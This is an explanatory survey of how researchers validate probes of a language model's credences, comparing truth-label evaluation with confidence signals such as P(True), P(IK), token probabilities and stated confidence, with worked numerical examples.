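# Validating probes for a language model's credences against the model's own confidence

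## Why true and false labels cannot by themselves validate a credence probe

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is sure that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 1 in rain, and someone who thinks rain and no rain equally likely has a credence of 0.5. Researchers would like to measure the credences of large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A reliable measurement would show which answers a model is unsure of and when it writes something that conflicts with its own credences. One proposed instrument is the credence probe, a small separate model that reads a language model's internal activity as the language model processes a statement, and returns a number meant to be the language model's credence in that statement.

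It is unclear whether language models have credences for a probe to measure. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that they plausibly do, but that current evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if the credences exist, the usual experimental techniques may generally give wrong values for them. For now, talk of what a model "believes" is therefore shorthand for an internal state that would function as a belief, if the model has such a state.

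Researchers cannot directly observe a model's credence to compare it with the probe's number. They can instead test whether the probe gives high numbers to statements that are indisputably true and low numbers to ones that are indisputably false. This test catches a broken probe, but if the model believes a false statement, the labels count a correct reading of that belief as an error.

### What a linear probe computes

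A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers and transforms the lists through a long series of layers. The numbers at a given token and layer are the activations. Write $h$ for one such list, which in a large model has thousands of entries. A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, and $b$ is a single number. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1: a sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. The language model itself stays frozen. Training the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$, and what the probe ends up reading depends heavily on the target that the researcher trains it toward.

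The most common training target is a truth label. For example, in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, using 800 question-and-answer examples from each of three trivia and science datasets. Half the examples had correct answers, and half had wrong answers written by another model. A close variant uses the correctness of the model's own answers as the label. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls a probe of this kind, a small transformer rather than a linear probe, the "confidence probe", although its training labels record only whether the final answer was right. The name conflates the model's own estimate of the chance that the answer is right with the estimate that an outsider with access to the activations would make.

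A probe can also learn from coherence, with no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) for this purpose. They write out each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" ($x^+$) and once answered "No" ($x^-$), and collect the activations for both. They subtract the average activation of each group, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. Then they choose $w$ and $b$ to minimise, over $n$ questions,

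$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

The squared bracket is zero when the scores of a statement and its negation sum to 1, as probabilities should. A probe that returned 0.5 for everything would satisfy this, so the second term is there to rule it out. But that term also pushes every moderate credence toward certainty. If the model's credence in "Yes" is 0.6, a probe that reports 0.6 and 0.4 incurs a loss of 0.16 from the second term, while a probe that reports 1 and 0 incurs none.

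CCS also leaves open which end of the scale means "true". Although CCS trains without labels, Burns and colleagues used labels in their evaluation, both to pick the orientation with the higher accuracy and to judge the method overall. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. *Does It Know?* extends CCS with an "uncertain" class and tests it partly on news events from after a model's training cutoff. These events are a clever choice because one can say something about what the model ought to believe without knowing whether they happened, though a model can have a confident expectation about an event it has never read about.

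The remaining target is a signal of the model's own confidence. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied in meaning, which is called semantic entropy. They then trained a linear probe to predict from a single set of activations whether semantic entropy would be high or low. This training uses no answer key. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) compares probes trained on correctness labels, on semantic entropy, and on a confidence score that the paper introduces. In one version, the probe learns to predict the raw score instead of a high-or-low label.

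### A model that believes a misconception

Suppose a language model has a credence of 0.9 that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. The claim is false but popular, and a model that learns by imitating human text may well absorb it. Suppose also that the model has sensible credences in three easier statements, and that two probes read its activations. The faithful probe returns the model's credence exactly for all four statements. The error-detecting probe returns the same numbers for the easier statements but 0.1 for the Great Wall claim, because it responds to some feature of the activations that is associated with popular myths.

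| Statement | Label | Model's credence | Faithful probe | Error-detecting probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 (true) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copper conducts electricity | 1 (true) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Penguins can fly | 0 (false) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | 0 (false) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Three measures are standard for scoring such numbers against labels.

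The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probe's score and the label, so lower is better. The faithful probe gets (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81)/4 = 0.21, while the error-detecting probe gets 0.01.

A probe is calibrated if 70% of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other score. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a probe is from this. To compute it, we sort the statements into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction of statements that are true, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of statements in its bin. The faithful probe gives three statements 0.9, and two of them are true, so the gap is 0.233. It gives one statement 0.1, and that statement is false, so the gap is 0.1. Its ECE is ¾ × 0.233 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.20. The error-detecting probe has a gap of 0.1 in both bins, so its ECE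 is 0.10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. There are four true-false pairs here. The faithful probe orders two of them correctly and ties on the two that involve the Great Wall, so its AUROC is 0.75. The error-detecting probe orders all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

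A probe can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A useless probe that returns 0.5 for all four statements has an ECE of 0, since half of them are true, but its AUROC is 0.5 (chance level) and its Brier score is 0.25. Halving every score of the error-detecting probe leaves its AUROC at 1, because the order has not changed, but raises its ECE to 0.30.

The faithful probe does worse than the error-detecting probe on all three measures, even though it is off from the model's credence by 0 on average and the error-detecting probe is off by 0.2. In practice, nobody has the model's credence to make this comparison.

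Strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, do not solve this problem, even though they reward honest credences. A forecaster with credence $c$ who announces $x$ expects a Brier penalty of $c(1-x)^2 + (1-c)x^2$, which is smallest at $x = c$. But that expectation is calculated from the forecaster's own credence, while the labels depend on what is actually true. If a fraction $q$ of statements of some kind is true, the announcement with the lowest average penalty is $x = q$, whatever the model believes. For misconceptions, $c$ is high and $q$ is 0. Training a probe on truth labels causes the same problem, because it pulls the probe's output toward the frequency of truth among statements with similar activations, which matches the model's credence only where that credence is accurate.

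### Two cases from the laboratory

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) created a real counterpart of the Great Wall example in *Believe It or Not* by implanting false facts in language models, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Their most effective method was to continue a model's training on tens of thousands of synthetic documents written as if the fact were true. For most facts, the trained model then used the falsehood in related tasks and defended it in debate, which is strong behavioural evidence of belief. An ordinary truth probe, trained on unrelated general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts they had displaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. An evaluator who looked only at the labels would conclude that the probe had failed, even though its classifications mostly matched the model's apparent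 beliefs.

Slocum and colleagues then built something close to the error-detecting probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on all but one of these domains, then tested them on the one left out. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, missing only the most plausible ones. But Slocum and colleagues caution that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". The synthetic documents differ from ordinary web text in word choice, for example, and a probe can use such differences whether or not the model doubts the implanted facts.

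The experiment does not validate the ordinary probe either. When a system prompt only told the model that the falsehood was true, the ordinary probe again classified the falsehood as true for most facts, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Perhaps the probe correctly detected a shallow, temporary belief, or perhaps it detected how plausible the context made the falsehood. Truth labels do not help decide between these explanations.

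Yang and Jia provide similar evidence. They tested their probes on models' own answers. Of the wrong answers, they kept only those that the same model contradicted when asked about the facts separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City but give a different birthplace when asked directly. The probes were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting whether the model would go on to retract its answer. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes track the model's belief at that moment rather than the truth. This reading rests on the reasonable assumption that retraction is a sign of disbelief. It also raises the complication that a model's belief while answering may differ from the belief that a direct question brings out.

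### Why accuracy still counts for something

Truth still matters. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as belief-like. Accuracy requires the readings to be right on questions where one expects the model to have true beliefs; if the readings are credences, they should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule. Coherence requires them to respect logic and probability, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same under rephrasing. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires the model to draw on the representation in producing its output, which has to be tested by altering the representation and observing what changes.

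Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy among their criteria, even though models can be wrong, mainly because if language models have beliefs, the truth of many of those beliefs should be part of why the models perform well. A representation that was mostly wrong while the model was mostly right would not explain the model's success. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which seems more appropriate for a model trained on misleading text, but rejected the idea because hardly anyone can say what a model ought to conclude from most of the internet.

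They connect this requirement to the principle of charity, which is central to Donald Davidson's account of interpretation. To understand a speaker of an unknown language, an interpreter has to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, because otherwise the interpreter could not match utterances to the world. This assumption covers plain matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room. It does not cover subjects like monetary policy, and the speaker can still be wrong about many things. Similarly, a probe should be right about plain claims such as "Paris is in France", and one that gets them wrong is probably not measuring belief.

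Herrmann and Levinstein concede that testing a probe against true and false labels requires statements that are settled, unambiguous and likely to be familiar to the model. This excludes most of philosophy, economics and forecasting, where one would most like to know what a model thinks. Even among the permitted statements, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners, and a probe for any of these would pass. Requiring coherence does not rule them out, because "most Westerners believe it" is also roughly consistent across a statement and its negation. The problem also arises in practice, as some accurate probes failed as soon as researchers added negated sentences. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), truth probes ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 in one model and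 0.99 in another, yet the paper lists among its limitations that the probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) treats it as long established that an accurate probe need not measure the property it is named for.

The two probes in the table above differ only on the Great Wall statement. A charitable test set would omit that statement, since nobody would confidently expect the model to be right about it, and the two probes would then get identical scores on every measure. If the statement is included, the wrong probe scores better against the labels. Some studies deliberately exclude such cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently over five samples, and discards the questions on which that answer is false. This is sensible for its purpose, which is to find out whether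 a lie detector recovers a fact that the model can state but contradicts in role-play. However, the remaining questions cannot distinguish a probe for the default belief from a probe for the truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein hope that a method established on true beliefs will extend to false ones. We cannot use truth labels to check whether it does.

### When the label is about something the model has never met

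Labels and beliefs can diverge through ignorance as well as misconception, and ignorance is probably the more common cause. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) list three flawed assumptions in the probing literature, one of which is that ground-truth labels can serve as a proxy for a model's knowledge. Their example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can label it false by checking a map, but the model may never have encountered Bissau in training and so may have no knowledge for the label to represent. They argue that training a probe on such labels builds our labelling choices into the probe and presents them as the model's own distinctions.

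Their second complaint is that wrapping a probe's raw output in a sigmoid forces it to lie between 0 and 1 but doesn't make it a calibrated probability. A score of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot find the relevant information in the activations, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad respond with a probe that has three classes (true, false, neither) and train the "neither" class on statements about invented entities, such as a city of Staakess in Marbate. This is an improvement when a model is ignorant, because no model should have a belief about Staakess. It helps less with misconceptions, because the method statistically guarantees that its set of predicted labels will contain the correct one at a chosen rate, but the dataset still determines which label is correct.

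### The model's own confidence as a substitute

Since labels describe the world and the probe is supposed to describe the model, it is natural to validate the probe against something that also comes from the model. Candidates include the probability a model puts on its answer or on the word "True", the confidence it states when asked, and an estimate, made before it answers, of whether it knows the answer, written P(IK). Such a signal serves as surrogate ground truth, a measurable stand-in for the credence that nobody can observe. In the Great Wall example, a probability of 0.9 on "True" would agree with the faithful probe, whereas the label disagreed with it.

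There is some evidence that activations reflect signals of this kind more closely than they reflect correctness. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes predicted semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and task, and that semantic entropy was easier to predict from activations than correctness was. On kinds of questions absent from the training data, the probes trained on semantic entropy also predicted *correctness* better than probes trained on correctness did, by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC. They suggest that probes can find uncertainty more easily because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends partly on outside facts. They also mention that the probes trained on correctness may have learned quirks of their training datasets, such as which topics the model tends to get right.

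The surrogate is itself a measurement, and nobody has validated it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) derives its probe labels from semantic entropy and describes them as a behavioural measure. That seems right, because the labels record how a model's answers vary, and its degree of belief has to be inferred from that. Keeling and Street doubt this inference, whether it starts from stated confidence, repeated sampling or output probabilities. Good calibration does not settle the matter, since a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. Supposedly internal signals sometimes depend on truth labels too. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses labelled items to rescale P(IK) and P(True), the probability on "True" when a model is asked whether its answer is correct, before treating either as a probability of being correct.

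A little algebra shows what a comparison can and cannot reveal. Let $c$ be the model's credence in a statement, and write the probe's reading as $c + e_p$ and the surrogate's as $c + e_s$, where each $e$ is an error. Subtract one from the other and $c$ drops out:

$$(c + e_p) - (c + e_s) = e_p - e_s$$

The researcher sees only the difference between two errors. It is zero when both readings are right, and also when both are wrong by the same amount. If it is large, at least one reading is off, but the researcher cannot tell which. If later training had taught the model to answer "False" to the Great Wall claim while the old belief still guided everything else it wrote about the Moon, the surrogate would read 0.1 and favour the error-detecting probe.

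The same ambiguity arises when a model's reports conflict. A model may put more confidence in "A and B" than in A alone, which no coherent set of credences allows. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the method of eliciting them distorts them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that calls an event 60% likely but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Such conflicts are much rarer in the most capable models. In weaker ones, the paper's results suggest, answers to differently framed questions can sometimes come from a single internal variable that the model converts to numbers on a different scale each time. If the surrogate's scale is off, a probe that reads the variable perfectly will still give different numbers from the surrogate, even when both rank the statements in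 the same order.

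## What token probabilities, stated confidence and P(IK) each measure

Keeling and Street illustrate three ways to measure a model's confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model for a percentage, ask it 100 times who directed the film and count how often it names Fincher, or ask whether the statement is true and look up the probability it gives to the word "True". All three are meant to measure confidence in the same proposition, but the signals that researchers compare with probes often concern different propositions. They may measure confidence that a statement is true, that an answer the model has just given is correct, or that the model can answer a question at all. Even a model with perfectly coherent credences would give different numbers for these.

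### The probability of an answer's wording

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. If $x$ is the prompt and the answer $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the probability that the model writes exactly this answer is

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

This is the sequence probability. It shrinks as the answer gets longer: fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

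$$\bar{P}(a \mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\Big)$$

which is 0.8 for the same fifty tokens. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged over tokens for this reason. In programming tasks, harder problems naturally need longer answers, so an unnormalized score would partly measure length. But the length-normalized score is no longer the probability of any event, and the scores of two incompatible answers can add up to more than 1.

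Taken literally, both formulas are about which words come next, so they also depend on how the model would phrase an answer it believes. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they mean the same thing. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the loss. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the list of answer options and $G_\ell$ is the set of all wordings equivalent to option $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself, the probability lost to other wordings is

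$$\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

In an example from "Surface Form Competition", strings that aren't among the listed options take so much probability from the correct option, "whirlpool bath", that the model appears to prefer "puddle". This cannot happen if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

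Labelling the options with letters avoids most of this trouble, because each answer is then a single token. In this format, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and that calibration was poorer when the models had to write the option out. But a letter's probability depends on the other options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, which suggests that the models were better at comparing options than at judging each one on its own.

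Later training can also distort token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues further trained a model with human feedback, and its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. They largely fixed this on three evaluations by raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the distribution without changing the order of the options. They warn that adjusting the temperature might not fix miscalibration caused by more intensive training.

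### The probability of "True"

A researcher who wants the model's confidence in a statement can ask whether it is true and look at the next token. Let $p_T$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities of "True" and "False". The renormalized probability of "True" is

$$\frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F}$$

Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" matters because the model may put much of its probability on other words. If "True" gets 0.3 and "False" gets 0.1, the raw probability of "True" looks like disbelief, but the renormalized value is 0.75. But if most of the remaining 0.6 is on "Maybe", renormalizing discards a sign of doubt. A general tendency to favor either word also shifts the result for every statement.

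P(True) applies the same method to the model's own answers. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced it, sampled an answer to a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" They then showed the model the question and proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability of (A). The proposition is now "my answer is correct", although the model has no explicit way of knowing that it wrote the answer.

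"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and programming. It measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. The model also judged short answers better when it first saw five of its own sampled answers, but P(True) then partly reflects how much those samples agree.

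### Stated confidence and prompted P(IK)

To measure stated confidence, the researcher asks the model for a number and extracts it from the model's text. With a widely used prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), the model gives its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Tian and colleagues found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities, often with half the expected calibration error.

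A model's stated confidence is generated text, so the model might be almost as likely to write "0.6" as "0.8", and the researcher sees only the number it writes. The requested format can also change the number. The prompt determines what the confidence is about. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses one prompt that asks for confidence in an answer the model has just given, and another that asks, before the model answers, for confidence in its "ability to generate the correct answer".

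The second prompt asks for P(IK), which Kadavath and colleagues define as the probability the model assigns to answering correctly when it samples at temperature 1. At that temperature, the model draws each token in proportion to its probability. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the prompt that tells the model not to solve the problem and asks it to think briefly about the number of steps and possible failures before giving a percentage. The researcher can also ask "Do you know the answer?" and take the probability the model assigns to "Yes". Neither method requires an answer key.

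### One state of knowledge, seven numbers

In an invented example, a model has a credence of 0.62 that Anna Lindqvist painted *The Grey Harbour*, 0.30 that Marta Oberg did, and 0.08 spread thinly over many other painters. When asked who painted it, the model names each painter with probability equal to its credence. It writes "Anna Lindqvist" with probability 0.50 and only "Lindqvist" with probability 0.12. Each first name and surname is one token, and no other candidate is called Anna. Every signal reflects the model's state without error.

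| Signal | What it is about | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Renormalized "True" for "Marta Oberg painted *The Grey Harbour*" | This statement is true | 0.30 |
| P(True) after the model answers "Anna Lindqvist" | My answer is correct | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence in the same answer, to the nearest 10% | My answer is correct | 0.60 |
| Prompted P(IK) | I can answer this question | 0.47 |
| Probability of the letter for Lindqvist, with only Lindqvist and Oberg as options | It was Lindqvist rather than Oberg | 0.67 |
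| Sequence probability of "Anna Lindqvist" | These words come next | 0.50 |
| Length-normalized probability of "Anna Lindqvist" | Geometric mean of the token probabilities | 0.71 |

The value for P(IK) comes from considering each answer the model might give. If it gives answer $i$ with probability $s_i$ and has credence $c_i$ in that answer, its expected chance of being right is

$$\text{P(IK)} = \sum_i s_i c_i = 0.62 \times 0.62 + 0.30 \times 0.30 \approx 0.47$$

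with almost nothing from the other painters. If the model always gave its top answer, P(IK) would be 0.62. The letter's value is 0.62/(0.62 + 0.30). The length-normalized score is the square root of 0.50 × 1, since "Lindqvist" is certain to follow "Anna".

A probe that reads the activations for "Marta Oberg painted *The Grey Harbour*" should return 0.30. The fair comparison is with the renormalized probability of "True" for that statement, or with the model's stated confidence in it. P(True) becomes a fair comparison if the probe reads the model's own answer as a statement, here "Anna Lindqvist painted *The Grey Harbour*".

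P(IK) is 0.47 whichever painter the statement names, so it cannot show that the model favours Lindqvist. A faithful probe's output would differ from P(IK) by about 0.15 on one statement and 0.17 on the other. To use P(IK) anyway, a researcher could run the probe on every plausible answer, estimate how often the model gives each answer, and combine the probe outputs and frequencies with the formula above.

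### P(IK) as a trained predictor

The best-known version of P(IK) comes from a value head, a trained component that converts the model's final-layer activations at the end of the question into a score. Kadavath and colleagues also tried prompting the model for a percentage in steps of ten, but saw no major gains in early experiments. To make training data for the value head, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and checked every answer against the answer key. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which trained the head toward a score of two-thirds. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the head.

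They then compared the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) with its success rate on new questions. To compute AUROC, they counted a question as known if more than half of the model's 30 answers were correct.

| Task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on the first four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
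| Missing word in a story | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The head trained only on trivia could discriminate to some extent on new tasks, and very well on arithmetic, but its calibration carried over badly. On the story task, it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 0.5. Wider training also raised the head's AUROC on the word problems, which were new to both versions of the head.

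The head also responded to information that it had never seen in training. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Correct hints for word problems also raised P(IK), and misleading hints raised it by less. These results make it unlikely that the head had merely memorized which trivia topics were hard.

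A P(IK) head could still be estimating how hard a question is for language models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained heads for two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463, compared with 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. For B, the averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each head therefore captured a little about its own model. They also trained each model to predict which questions the other would answer correctly. B predicted A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both, but B predicted its own successes better than A did (0.872 against 0.846). At least for A, access to the model's own activations gave no advantage.

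Comparing a credence probe with this kind of P(IK) means comparing two trained predictors, and P(IK) is trained on the truth labels that the comparison was supposed to avoid. In the painting example, the training label would be about 0.62 if Lindqvist was the painter and about 0.30 if Oberg was, although the model's state of knowledge is the same in both cases. The problem is worse in the Great Wall example, where a model that confidently gives the popular answer 30 times gets a label of 0. A head that had learned to recognize popular myths would give a low P(IK) and seem to support the error-detecting probe, but their agreement would be a shared error, since both would have learned from answer keys to flag myths. Fine-tuning further complicates the comparison because the head reads the activations of an altered model, while a credence probe reads those of the original.

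Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked more closely at what such training teaches. They trained ten open models to predict the probability they would give to the correct option of a multiple-choice question, before answering it. They compared the trained confidence with this probability, which they call accuracy, and with output consistency, defined as

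$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option, even a wrong one.

On arithmetic topics that were absent from training but similar to the training topics, one model's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model was highly confident on many questions that it reliably got wrong. A trained P(IK) therefore seems to track accuracy more closely on questions near the training data and consistency more closely on questions further from it. Consistency is closer to what one wants from a measure of credence, but P(IK) does not show which answer the model consistently gives.

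P(IK) obtained by prompting does not use the answer key, but it has predicted success poorly. When Yax and colleagues asked the untrained models how accurate they would be, the replies had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, compared with 0.73 after training. These figures differ in method as well as training, since the first comes from written numbers and the second from a trained probe. A correlation near zero also does not prove that the written numbers misreport the models' credences, because a model can report its credence accurately and still be wrong about its own abilities. But it leaves little reason to use the written numbers to judge a probe.

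Studies use the name "P(IK)" for different quantities. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), it is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the answer key, which Kadavath and colleagues would call "ground truth P(IK)". A measure read from a token probability can also depend on labels. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) describes calibration tuning, which fine-tunes a model to judge whether a proposed answer is correct and then reads the judgment from a token probability. The result looks like P(True), but it depends on an answer key just as the value head does.

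### Four signals on the same statements

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, took care to keep the propositions apart. They compared the signals on eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families, with separate experiments for "this statement is true" and "I can answer this question". For the first, they took facts from Wikipedia, such as where Victor Hugo was born, and made a false version of each by swapping in another item of the same type. They then obtained four scores for every statement:

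- the output of a probe, a small three-layer network that they trained on 54,000 labelled statements
- the average log-probability of the statement's tokens
- the log-probability of "Yes" after a question about whether the statement was true, which they call a surrogate token probability
- the model's stated confidence that the statement was correct, on a scale from 1 to 10

They measured how well each score separated true statements from false ones using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Like AUROC, AUPRC depends only on the ranking, but its chance level is the share of true cases, here 0.5. The probe scored highest on every model, beating the average log-probability by about 0.3. Stated confidence in one instruction-tuned Mistral model came close, and everything else was at least 0.1 behind. Stated confidence and the probability of "Yes" worked better in instruction-tuned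 models, which is unsurprising because both depend on the model following a prompt.

For the second proposition they used short questions about people and places, and scored each method on how well it predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe again scored highest, though its best AUPRC was about 0.1 lower than for statements. Except on one Falcon model, the untrained methods were near or below chance. The comparison with the sequence score is weaker than it sounds, because for P(IK) that score was the average log-probability of the *question's* tokens. It measured how predictable the question's wording was to the model and didn't involve an answer.

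The experiment does not show that the probe is the best measure of credence, because it scored every method against truth or correctness and only the probe had trained on such labels. Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. When they tested the probes on statements built from the second dataset, AUPRC dropped by 0.15 to 0.31, to between 0.59 and 0.81. These scores are still above chance, so the probes had learned something general. The probability of "Yes" may also have been at a disadvantage, because the prompt offered "Maybe" as a third option and they did not renormalize the score against "No".

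Their paraphrase test bears more directly on credence, because someone certain that Paris is a city in France should be just as certain that it is a French city. Mahaut and colleagues generated about eight rewordings of each statement and question. Every method's overall AUPRC stayed fairly stable across the rewordings. The probe's varied the most, with a standard deviation of at most 3 percentage points. For many individual facts, the probe gave nearly the same score to every wording, but for others the scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 means that about half of the wordings scored near 1 and the rest near 0.

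Mahaut and colleagues think this happens because the models have not learned some facts independently of particular wordings. The data fit equally well with the model's credence being steady and the probe being sensitive to wording. The paper reports this analysis only for the probe. The first explanation would be more plausible if the probability of "True" also shifted in the same direction on the same rewordings.

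### The same answer in different prompts

A researcher reading an answer's token probability has to choose what text comes before the answer, even when the two signals being compared are about the same proposition. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They asked five open models questions from four datasets (20 combinations), using the prompt from Tian and colleagues to get an answer and a stated confidence. They then held the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and computed the answer's length-normalized probability after different prompts.

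The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers also changed, which a uniform rise would not have caused. The AUROC of the token probability for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence was the same in both comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.702. On average, then, stated confidence is a better signal than the token probability after the bare question but a worse one than the token probability after the original prompt. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the 95% intervals excluded a tie both times. It also changed in 8 when Kim and Kang compared calibration error instead.

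Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. The request for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking. This is probably because a bare question lets the model start with a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability even when the model is confident in its content. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Those prompts always asked for a single letter, the average change in AUROC was only 0.043, and which signal was better never changed. Model size does not seem to be the reason, since four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as large as those in the main results.

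A further experiment shows that token probability favours the answer the prompt itself produced. Kim and Kang took two answers from the same model to the same question, one from the confidence prompt and one from a prompt that asked only for a short guess. After the bare question, the average probabilities of the two answers differed by only 0.008. After the confidence prompt, the answer it had produced scored 0.187 higher.

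Stated confidence was also sensitive to wording. When Kim and Kang inserted an answer and let the model write only the probability, the model gave the standard form of a correct trivia answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. It gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. Rewording a correct answer therefore affected stated confidence about twice as much as replacing it with a wrong one.

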